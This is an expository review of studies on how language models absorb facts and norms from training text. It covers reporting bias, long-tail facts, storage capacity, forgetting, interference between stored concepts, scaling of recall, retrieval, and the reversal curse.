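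In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) use earlier data on 18 months of Reddit comments. Only 3.1% of active accounts had posted a comment that software rated as severely toxic, but those accounts wrote 33.3% of all comments, toxic or not, which is about 16 times as many per account as everyone else. Some of this association is automatic, because an account with thousands of comments has more chances to post a toxic one. The 3.1% figure also depends on the threshold, which counts a comment as severely toxic if the software predicted that nine in ten readers would find it so. With a threshold of five in ten, the share of accounts rises to 33.1%.

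When Lee and colleagues asked about these results, Americans guessed on average that 38% of accounts had posted toxic comments and that those accounts wrote 38% of the content. They were nearly right about the amount of text but greatly overestimated the number of people. A language model learns from the text and usually can't reliably tell how many people wrote it, so it could easily make the same mistake.

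To study who stays silent, Oswald and colleagues recruited 520 Americans to discuss 20 political issues in six private Reddit communities over four weeks. Of these, 331 commented. Those who only read were more likely to find the discussions toxic and disrespectful. Among those who commented, men wrote more, as did people who saw the group as toxic and polarised and people who felt their views were far from the group's. Paying people $2 for each day they commented made participation more equal, but reminders to be civil had no detectable effect. The experiment is good evidence that people who dislike hostile argument stay out of it, but it does not establish that the silent members held different opinions on the issues.

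Platform design may add to the effect. Many sites show how many likes a post gets but not how many dislikes, so a post that pleases 50 readers and annoys 500 can look like a success to its author. *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression* (Konovalova, Le Mens and Schöll, 2023) reports simulations in which people generally expressed more extreme opinions when they could not see negative reactions.

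It is unclear how much of this distortion reaches a model. Crawlers cannot fetch posts that require a login, and quality filters probably remove many quarrels. Ceron and colleagues found that few of the documents they sampled leaned left or right, so the distortion is likely to be worst on disputed political questions, where frequent posters supply more of the text.

### Whether models recover what the text leaves out

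People reveal much that they never state. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Gordon and Van Durme proposed collecting such sentences to learn what is normal, and Gordon and Schubert had already used simple textual patterns to estimate how often people sleep or eat a sandwich. Textbooks and picture books may also state what adults leave unsaid. A model trained on this text might combine the clues without anyone programming it to look for them.

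In the first tests, language models matched the real frequencies of everyday actions and events less closely than simple phrase counts from the web did. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) used US statistics to estimate how often people breathe, eat, die and so on over a lifetime. They compared these estimates with the phrase counts and with the scores that three early models gave to words completing sentences such as "The person is". The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the estimated frequencies, where a higher number means a worse match, was 2.94 for the phrase counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. The models did better than the counts on some common actions, including blinking and eating, but exaggerated rare events. For example, BERT's most likely completion of "The person is" was "killed".

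A good predictor of text should give newsworthy continuations of "The person is" a high probability, since nobody writes "The person is breathing" without a reason. Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that model scores are not estimates of frequency, although researchers often use them as a rough measure of plausibility. The result is better evidence of what a model writes unprompted than of how it could answer if asked how often people breathe.

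Questions about colour test this more directly. Paik and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, found that early models followed the colours in text more closely than the colours people see, and exaggerated the text's bias by 5% to 6%. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues then tested much larger models on the same 521 objects, with prompts such as "It is known that most bananas have the color". For the 198 objects with one typical colour, phrase counts from Google's books were right 43.9% of the time and RoBERTa 42.9%. The largest GPT-3 model scored 82.3% and Google's largest PaLM model 80.8%. As models in each family grew, their answers moved closer to human judgements, while their similarity to the phrase counts levelled off or declined.

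Those two scores came from prompts with five worked examples. Without examples, GPT-3 scored 71.2% and PaLM 53.0%, so PaLM had learned many colours that it did not produce until the prompt made the task clear. The larger models may have inferred colours from scattered clues, or they may have remembered more of the passages that state them, which would not help with facts that no text states.

Most airplanes have both wings and passengers, but people regard only the wings as part of what makes something an airplane. *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction* (2026) tested whether models make this distinction, after controlling for how common each property is. Six older models largely failed. GPT-3.5 made the distinction weakly (t = 2.05), and GPT-4 made it clearly (t = 5.18).

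*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) tested twelve models on general statements about kinds. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters rated most properties as mildly striking, however common they were. Larger models and reasoning models rated common properties as unremarkable, as expected if they had learned what is normal. A harder test used properties that are characteristic of a kind but found in only a minority of its members, such as manes in lions. Seven of the twelve models rated these as more characteristic than properties that people judged more common, and the other five showed no significant difference.

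These successes mostly come from models that answer questions. Base models do less well when researchers look only at the probabilities they assign to sentences. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested 35 base models this way and found that their predictions did not reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones.

### What images add

Photographs show what writers omit, so training models on them should help. Studies cited in *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) found that it does help with colour. The paper also notes that blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals reflect the poor information in sighted people's speech, so the gap affects people as well as models.

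However, models usually learn from images paired with captions, and people leave things out of captions too. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION-2B, a large web collection, describe where one object is relative to another, and 0.1% describe what is absent. The single word "black" appears in 3.2%. Colour is also easier to learn because black shoes and a black horse share a visible colour, while scenes from "before a game" and "before an exam" have little in common visually. A model's success with colour is therefore a poor guide to how well it learns other things people leave unstated.

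Kamath and colleagues asked models trained on these captions about position, number, absence and time. Across 32 models, greater size and more training helped somewhat with counting but hardly at all with the other three. Adding captions translated from other languages lowered three of the four scores for the one model they tried. Stronger commercial models did better, but OpenAI's o1, from 2024, answered only 64.7% of the absence questions correctly, though people found those questions trivial.

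Asking people to mention what they normally omit worked much better. When people were given a standard captioning instruction, 2 of 100 captions mentioned something absent and another 2 mentioned a relation in time. When the instructions asked for these things, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. This is strong evidence that people leave such information out because they see no need for it. The benefit to models is less certain. Further training on data in which 39% of examples involved counting raised one model's counting score from 49.8% to 54.4%, while the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 50.7%.

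A model can also learn the typical case too well. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) tested models on pictures that defy expectations, and most models named the object's colour correctly only around 30% of the time. The study suggests that what the models had learned about normal colours may have interfered with recognising the colours in the pictures.

### Recovering unstated values

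Values also leave indirect traces in text. "Sorry I'm late" implies that people ought to be punctual, and an excuse for missing a funeral implies that relatives should attend. A model that can infer the colour of a banana might learn widely shared norms in the same way. Etiquette guides and survey reports also state many norms outright.

The tests of colour and typicality support this only weakly, because most people agree on the answers. Values differ between groups, and a person who keeps an unpopular opinion private may leave no clue to it in any text. Photographs show little about people's opinions, and asking people directly means running a survey. Knowing what others think also differs from answering as they would, as Grief-Albert and colleagues found with the Olmo model.

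## Why rare facts are learned poorly

Models also fail to learn much of what people do write down. Most facts in a corpus are long-tail facts, which appear only a few times, such as the founding year of a provincial museum. A model may be trained on such a fact several times and still be unable to state it. The second explanation of value mismatch is based on this failure.

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted how often randomly chosen people, places, organisations, artworks and products appear in the 7.4 trillion tokens of Olmo's training data. A few names were extremely common and most were rare. The researchers then had a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model judge which name in each of many pairs was more popular. The resulting rankings correlated more strongly with the counts (0.80) than with Wikipedia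 page views (0.76), and the gap was wider among the rarest names (0.31 for counts and 0.10 for page views). The study did not test what the model knew about each name.

### How the loss weights a fact by its frequency

Pre-training minimises the average loss over all tokens, so each appearance of a fact counts equally. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 wherever some fact appears, and further training could raise this to 0.9. The loss at each appearance would fall by about 2.2, from 2.30 to 0.11. The total loss would fall by about 22,000 if the fact appears 10,000 times in the corpus, but by only about 22 if it appears 10 times.

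Training adjusts each parameter according to the gradient, which measures how much a small change in that parameter would alter the loss. On average, the rare fact contributes a thousandth as much to the gradient as the common one. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) call this "gradient dilution". They add that updates from more common text often overwrite what little the model has learned about a rare fact.

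This weighting matters because real models have limited parameters, and developers stop training them well before they match the corpus's frequencies for rare facts. The order in which a model learns things therefore affects what it knows at the end. A model with unlimited parameters and training time would eventually match those frequencies despite the weighting.

### Accuracy and the number of relevant documents

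Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) provide the best-known evidence in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each of thousands of trivia questions, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the main subject of the question and the main subject of the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

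The counts are rough, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying where he was born. When the researchers read a sample of 300 documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained part of it. Of 10 documents counted as relevant to a question, only three or four may have stated the answer.

People who were given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues then trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the C4 corpus, chose 100 questions from each frequency band and deleted every document relevant to them, about 30% of the corpus. A second model, trained on the remaining documents, did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions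 with few, because the first had already answered most of them wrongly.

This is strong evidence that a model gets the knowledge from the documents. It is weaker evidence of how many documents a model needs, because the researchers deleted all of them instead of varying the number. The same facts would probably be rare in another corpus. When the researchers ranked trivia questions by their number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, the correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.87 to 0.97.

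Models learn a fact better when the training text states it often, and even a fact about a famous subject may be stated rarely. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 201 models on obscure and well-known facts, including the names and founding years of places and institutions. For the least prominent places and institutions, models gave the right name 30% of the time and the right year 26%. For the most prominent, they gave the right name 73% of the time but the right year only 47%. Li's explanation is that thousands of documents mention a famous bridge, but only a small fraction of them give its opening year.

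### How much a model can store

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much factual knowledge a model can store. They trained models from scratch on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. A fact with n equally likely values takes log₂(n) bits to store. A birth date from 67,200 possible dates takes about 16 bits, and a university from a list of 300 takes about 8. One person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work take about 47 bits in total.

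After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter. This held for models of different sizes and shapes and for several kinds of biography. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 16 billion bits. If a fact takes 50 bits, roughly as much as one of the invented biographies, that is 320 million facts, or 160 million at 1 bit per parameter. Li cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter, from a 2025 study by Morris and colleagues, which would raise the total to 576 million. Li also cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorise every fact in the public database Wikidata.

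Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks, so even a small model should have room for it. But these totals are based on models trained only on facts, whereas most web text contains few facts worth storing. When they made seven-eighths of the training tokens "junk", the models' capacity for useful facts with 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. If the same held for the 8-billion-parameter model, it would store 8 million facts instead of 160 million. Even after 1,000 exposures, models trained with junk stored somewhat less than models trained without it did after 100.

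Putting the same special token in front of every useful passage recovered most of the loss, reducing the factor from 20 to 2. A website's domain name at the top of each page could do the same job in real training data. The models evidently had room for many more facts than they stored without the token, and the token helped them pick out the useful passages. Some of what looks like a capacity limit may therefore come from the training method.

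*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition (2025)* offers a theory of which facts a model stores. It treats a fully trained model as one that makes the best possible use of a fixed capacity. Storing a fact takes up some bits and reduces the loss in proportion to how often the fact appears. In the earlier example, a 50-bit fact that appears 10,000 times reduces the loss by 440 per bit, while one that appears 10 times reduces it by 0.44 per bit, or 22 in total. If using those 50 bits to predict everyday phrases better would reduce the loss by more than 22, a model that used its capacity optimally would leave out the rare fact.

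In this theory, a model trained on a mixture of web pages and a fact-rich source learns little from the fact-rich source until that source's share of the mixture, or the model's capacity, passes a threshold. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rises gradually with the number of documents, with no sharp threshold. Their document counts were rough, which could have made a sharp threshold look gradual, and real models are also less efficient than the theory's ideal learner.

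All these experiments concern facts. Values that nearly everyone shares appear in a vast number of documents and probably take up little of a model's capacity, so limited capacity is unlikely to keep it from learning that theft is wrong. The customs of a small community are more like rare facts, and a model could easily fail to learn them even if its training text describes them accurately.

### Gains and forgetting during training

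In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied how models learn individual facts. They continued the pre-training of partly trained Olmo models and added passages about invented subjects, such as a fortieth government of Mars. After each training step, they measured the probability the model gave to the right words in sentences about those subjects. The probability jumped after every exposure to a passage, then declined as the model trained on other text. With ten exposures, each 100 steps apart, the gains built up.

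Each time the number of training steps since the last exposure doubled, the model lost roughly the same fraction of what it had gained. Identical copies of a passage produced larger gains than paraphrases, but the model also forgot them faster, and by the end of the experiment the results were similar.

Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold" from these curves. In a corpus of six trillion tokens, about the size of Olmo 3's, a fact that appears 10,000 times comes up every 600 million tokens on average, while one that appears 10 times comes up every 600 billion. If the interval is long enough for each gain to disappear before the next exposure, the model never learns the fact, however long training lasts. Doubling the corpus without changing its mix of facts would not help, because the interval would stay the same.

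The threshold is a hypothesis, which the researchers extrapolated from the rate of forgetting. They expect it to vary between facts, since related passages may reinforce a fact that the corpus rarely states. The estimated threshold also became dozens of times shorter when they cut the amount of text in each training step to a sixteenth. A model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure to a fact than one with 1 billion. However, a model that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens learned new facts no more readily than one that had trained on 170 billion.

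Before a model can recall facts about individuals, it has to learn how to look them up. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a model with 44 million parameters on biographies similar to Allen-Zhu and Li's. The model quickly learned which answers were plausible, such as which words name universities. It then made almost no progress in matching people to their universities for a long time, before recall began to improve. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.

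During the plateau, the model was developing the attention patterns that carry information from a person's name to the point where it has to give the answer. (Attention is how a model draws on earlier words in a passage.) When the researchers gave a new model the patterns from one that was past the plateau, the plateau disappeared.

Uneven data shortened the plateau, because the model could learn how to look people up from those who appeared often. It then learned the rarest people most slowly, which limited how much it learned overall. When training was short or the population was large, some imbalance still increased the total learned by the end. Training first on a subset of people and then on everyone in equal proportions worked even better. Common facts can therefore help a model learn rare ones, which the simple argument from the loss does not account for.

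Learning new facts can also make a model forget old ones. When Zucchet and colleagues trained an already trained model on biographies of new people, its recall of the original people fell sharply within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns hardly changed, so the damage was probably in the layers that store the associations between names and facts. Mixing in some of the original biographies reduced the final loss but did not prevent the initial drop.

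### How stored facts interfere with one another

A model represents each concept as a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the number of dimensions available. Large models have thousands of dimensions but store far more concepts than that, which researchers call superposition. The vectors then cannot all be at right angles, so when the model retrieves one concept, it also picks up traces of others. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, write the result of retrieving concept i as

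rᵢ = ⟨vᵢ, vᵢ⟩ + Σ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the overlap between two vectors and the sum runs over all the other concepts, j. The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference.

Two random vectors of length 1 in N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. Some overlaps are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. If 100 other concepts are active in a space of 10,000 dimensions, their combined interference is about √100 × 0.01 = 0.1. This noise would hide a concept with a signal of 0.05 but not one with a signal of 1.

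Frequent training strengthens the signal, and a larger model has less noise because it has more dimensions. Badhe and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that rare concepts may also face more interference because their vectors overlap more with those of other concepts.

### Model size and topic frequency together

Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from "energy", with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex database, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32. The models produced 8,913 references. An automated service checked each reference's title, authors, year and other details against scholarly databases, and another model judged whether the reference was relevant. Multiplying the two results gives a quality score between 0 and 1.

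Smith co-founded the checking service and so has a financial interest in it. The other four researchers checked a sample of its results by hand. Their ratings matched the service's in 94% of cases, and they found no invented references that it had accepted.

The researchers fitted a formula to the results for 16 models from four families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral). These are all "dense" models, which use every parameter for each token. The formula is

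quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. It accounts for 60% of the variation in quality across models and topics. Model size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 percentage points. Within single families, size explained 74% to 94% of the variation in models' average scores, but each family had only three to six models. Across all 38 models, including those whose size is secret, quality tended to rise with the number of works on a topic in every case but one.

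The table shows the scores this formula predicts. The last row goes beyond the sizes of the 16 models, which had between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters.

| Parameters | Topic with 1,000 works | Topic with 1 million works |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 1.6 trillion | 0.72 | 0.91 |

As models get larger, the gap in scores between the two topics first widens, because the smallest model does badly on both. The gap then narrows once the score for the common topic nears its maximum.

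The middle of the curve is almost straight, so the effects of model size and topic frequency are easy to compare there. In the Llama family, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by 0.224. Across the four families, a tenfold increase in the number of works raised it by 0.080. A topic with 1,000 times fewer works therefore scores 3 × 0.080 = 0.24 lower. A model would need about 12 times as many parameters (10^(0.24/0.224)) to make up the difference. The coefficients of the full formula, which pools all four families, give a factor of about 9.

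Smith and colleagues explain the formula by the ratio of signal to noise. They assume that the strength of a concept's signal is a power law in the concept's frequency in training text, that this frequency is a power law in the number of works on the topic, and that the number of dimensions available for facts is a power law in the number of parameters. They cannot test these assumptions separately with their data. They chose the S-shaped curve because it is convenient and stays between 0 and 1, and they acknowledge that other accounts could fit the results. The formula is therefore better supported as a description of how recall varies than as evidence of interference.

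The number of works on a topic is also an indirect measure of what a model saw in training. A broad topic such as health has many famous papers, so a model asked for any ten references can give the ones it learned best. For the topic with only 32 works, it has to name nearly a third of everything published. The difference between topics therefore partly reflects how famous their best-known works are.

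Larger models recalled less-cited papers, which does support the role of frequency. The genuine references from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter base version. Citation counts are only a proxy for how often a paper appears in training text, and the study covers only English-language scholarship. Models of the same size differed by as much as 0.23 in quality, so training methods also matter.

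### Whether larger models solve the problem

In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models that a model would need more than a quintillion (10¹⁸) parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Smith and colleagues' forecast is much lower. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on their rarest topic, preventing school dropout in rural areas. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on that topic, although their published coefficients give a figure closer to 33 trillion. The two studies used different tests (questions and references), but the gap between their forecasts is a reason to distrust long extrapolations.

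Li provides more direct evidence by testing recent models' factual knowledge. The test had 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, and 1,311 remained after Li removed ambiguous ones. Many concern the founding years of institutions or the work of little-known computer scientists, which a model cannot work out by reasoning. Across 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 15.9 percentage points to the score.

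Most of that gain comes from moderately obscure facts. A tenfold increase in model size added 7 points in the easiest tier, where most models already do well, 30 points in the fourth, and only 2 in the seventh, which has the most obscure facts. The strongest models in the study answered about 22% to 28% of the questions in the seventh tier correctly, and Li thinks some of these answers were lucky guesses. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 67% of the questions in the sixth tier correctly.

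Better training methods have not visibly reduced the number of parameters a model needs to store facts. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, factual recall scores at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. On GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, scores at a given size rose by about 2 points a month. Extra reasoning before answering also did little for recall, raising scores by an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models with and without it.

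Some of this result may come from how Li built and scored the test. Li used six reference models of increasing strength to sort questions into tiers, and dropped about 15% of candidate questions that a weaker model answered correctly but a stronger one missed. This strengthens the relationship between model size and score. The scoring may also hide progress over time, since it counts "I don't know" as a failure. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and scored 21.5 points lower overall. If newer open-weight models also refuse more often, their scores may understate how much they have learned.

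The interval for progress over time also includes gains of up to 4 points a year. Still, a small model released in 2026 probably doesn't know many more rare facts than a 2023 model of the same size, even if it reasons far better.

### What search can supply

Developers can also let a model look facts up through retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. The model can then read an answer it never learned. Kandpal and colleagues tried this with older models from the GPT-Neo family. Adding three Wikipedia paragraphs selected by a simple keyword search improved accuracy on facts at every level of frequency and helped most on rare ones. The search was slightly less likely to find the right paragraph for a rare fact.

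*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2026) compared retrieval with further training. The researchers chose 100 people and places, half common and half rare in the training data, and collected the latest versions of about 9,000 Wikipedia pages that mention them. They either continued training three models on these pages or let the models consult the pages while answering questions. The score is the average share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the model's answer. The table shows how many percentage points higher the score was for common subjects than for rare ones.

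| Model | Original model | After the best further training | Searching all pages | Given the right page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 16 | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 16 | 8 | −3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 17 | 12 | 4 |

Further training raised scores for both groups but left the gap almost unchanged. The models learned little about many of the rare subjects, and often forgot what they had learned about common ones as training went on. When the prompt included the right page, the gap nearly vanished, and for Llama 3.1 8B it reversed. When the software had to find that page among all the others, about half the gap remained for the two larger models and three-quarters for the smallest.

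This is good evidence that retrieval can make up for poor recall of rare facts. The further training was small in scale and trained only a limited set of added parameters, so it is weaker evidence about full pre-training. The search was easier than a real one because every page in the collection mentioned at least one of the 100 subjects. An assistant searching the live web has to find one useful page among billions, and many obscure subjects have no page as clear as a Wikipedia article.

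Retrieval helps only when the assistant searches. It may not search when a user asks for a short story set in a Malawian town, or for advice on a family quarrel, because neither request is obviously a question of fact. The answer then draws entirely on what the model learned in training, and common assumptions could shape it even if a search would have found an accurate description of local customs.

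Neither a larger model nor a better search engine can supply what nobody has written down.

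## Why equally common facts are not learned equally well

Whether a model learns and retains a fact depends on more than how often the fact appears in its training text. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) tested this with models trained on English Wikipedia. They labelled references, including pronouns and phrases such as "the team", to more than 7 million people, places and other subjects. This let them count how often a model had trained on a passage that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. They gave a model with 1 billion parameters the same test every 20,000 training steps. Between one test and the next, it learned 8% of the facts that appeared 1 to 10 times and forgot 5.2% of those that appeared more than 1,000 times.

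The model still learned common facts more often than rare ones, which explains some of the forgetting, because a model can forget only what it has learned. But if only frequency mattered, more than 1,000 mentions between two tests should have been enough to preserve a fact.

Other small models also miss very common facts. In *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), Christoph, Ploner and colleagues trained eight models of four designs on the same Wikipedia text. When the models chose answers from a list, they were right about 79% to 89% of facts with at least 1,024 mentions and 26% to 33% of facts with fewer.

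### How much frequency leaves unexplained

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an Olmo model with 7 billion parameters on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. The logarithm of a fact's frequency had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled it, averaged over facts of similar frequency. Squaring the correlation gives 0.86, so frequency leaves 14% of the variation in these averages unexplained. The averages also hide differences between individual facts.

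Frequency predicts much less well whether the model recalls an individual fact. For each language, the researchers chose the frequency cutoff that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it did not. The best cutoff classified between 60% (Spanish) and 84% (Greek) of facts correctly. In English it was right 82% of the time, but the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting success every time would have been almost as accurate. Nearly all the English facts were common, so something other than frequency must account for most of the failures in English.

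Part of the unexplained variation is counting error, because these counts, like those of Kandpal and colleagues, include documents that mention both names without stating the fact.

### The direction of a statement

A model trained on the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" may be unable to answer the question "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" Because the name comes first in the sentence, next-token training teaches the model to predict the title from the name, but not the name from the title.

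In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts that each linked a name to a description. Each fact had 30 paraphrases, all with the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the models gave the correct name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the correct description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, they were correct 50.0% of the time in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse. The models could reverse a statement when it appeared in the prompt, so they understood the relation.

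The researchers also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. Given a celebrity's name, it named the parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers did not know how often each order of the two names appeared in GPT-4's training text.

Word order seems to be the main cause. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained small models from scratch on invented families. With enough examples, the models could complete "A is the father of B. B is the son of" for people who had never appeared in training, so they had learned how the two relations correspond. They did much worse at recalling facts from training when a question reversed the order of the names. Training on both orders reduced the problem.

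The reversal curse is weaker in recent large models but has not disappeared. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it when given the text before it in the article. Among stored facts, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of questions in the article's order and 74% of reversed ones. When it reasoned before answering, the gap fell from 9 points to 2.

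Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when the models chose from a list of answers. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the link in both directions and just fail to retrieve it. But a list also lets a model work forwards from each candidate, so this test cannot rule out one-way storage. Many Wikipedia facts probably also appear elsewhere in the opposite order, which would make the reversed questions easier than those about Berglund and colleagues' invented facts.

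Even a larger corpus may state a rare fact in only one order. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens because so many facts are rare. Training models on text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact, reduced the problem. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing a 1-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data raised its success on reversed facts from near zero to 50%.

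Diffusion language models fill in missing words anywhere in a passage, so they should be less sensitive to order. Zhu and colleagues found no reversal problem in theirs, but *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites other recent analyses in which some failures remained.

### Variety of wording

Allen-Zhu and Li showed that a model can memorise a text without being able to answer questions about it. They trained models on six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of these people, and then asked them about the other half. The table shows how the results varied with the biographies when the model and training settings stayed the same.

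| Biographies for each person | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7 |
| One, with its sentences in random order | 4.4 |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41 |
| One wording, sentences in five orders | 70 |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6 |

Models trained on one biography per person could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered few questions about it correctly. Most of their correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. Training a larger model on each biography 1,350 times did not help.

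The researchers then tried to read each fact from the model's internal state as it processed a biography. With one biography per person, they could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the text stated it. The model had apparently linked the employer to details in the preceding sentences rather than to the person's name, and a question that gives only the name lacks those details. With five varied biographies per person, the researchers could read nearly every fact as soon as the name had appeared.

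The effect is probably smaller in ordinary training. When some people had many varied biographies, the models also became better at answering questions about people with only one. Mixing questions into pre-training raised accuracy to 86.6%, even when each person had only one biography. Real training text describes some people in many ways and includes pages of questions and answers, so a model may learn from these how to retrieve facts, including facts stated in only one way.

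Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that large models still have trouble retrieving rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed. Less popular subjects probably appear in fewer wordings, which could explain the difference, but the researchers had no access to the training text. Their storage test gave the model about 100 words of context, which may sometimes have helped it guess.

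Reasoning raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of the less popular facts by 20.1 points. Li found a much smaller gain, but Li's questions were often more obscure, so the models had probably never stored many of the answers.

How a passage refers to its subject may also matter. A sentence about where "he" was born is harder to learn from if the name appears several lines earlier. Gottesman and colleagues found that, among facts with more than 1,000 mentions, those the model got right appeared more often in passages that explicitly named both the subject and the answer. The rarest facts showed no such difference, since nearly all the passages about them used explicit names.

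### Competition from a better-known neighbour

Models sometimes answer a question about an obscure subject with a fact about a similar but more famous one, which researchers call knowledge overshadowing. Suppose a footballer and a botanist have the same name, and 10,000 passages give the footballer's birthplace while 100 give the botanist's. If the prompt contains only the name, a model that matches these frequencies gives the botanist's birthplace a probability of 100/10,100, or about 1%. Adding "botanist" to the prompt should change the answer, but only 100 passages train the model to make that distinction. Badhe and colleagues note that common settings for choosing the next word discard unlikely options, so a model may never output an answer with a probability of 1%.

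Gottesman and colleagues gave their model a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and then had it complete "The capital of France is". Early in training, it repeated the false answer in 58% to 78% of cases, depending on how often the subject had appeared with the true and false answers. Later in training, it was least likely to repeat the false answer when the subject and the true answer had appeared together in at least 100 training steps. A strong association can therefore outweigh a statement in the prompt. This is only indirect evidence about competition between two facts learned in training.

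### Fit with other facts

"Sparrows can fly" is easier to learn than "penguins can dive", because many similar facts about birds support it. In *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) tested this with a very small version of BERT, an early language model that predicts missing words. They divided invented subjects into groups of 250 whose members drew many of their attributes from a shared list of ten. Each fact appeared once in the training text. The model learned all the facts that fitted a group's pattern, but only about 80% of the exceptions.

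One explanation is that conforming facts take up less space. Choosing one of the 2,250 possible attributes takes log₂(2,250), or about 11 bits. Once the model has learned a group's list of ten, choosing from the list takes only 3.3 bits.

When the researchers included ten copies of each exception, the model learned all the exceptions, but its accuracy on conforming facts fell to about 90% because the two kinds of fact were competing for limited capacity. In another corpus, made up of 800,000 unrelated facts, the same small model learned almost nothing that appeared fewer than 15 times, whereas it often learned a fact from a single mention in the corpus with clear patterns. The corpora also differed in size and content, so patterns may not explain the whole difference.

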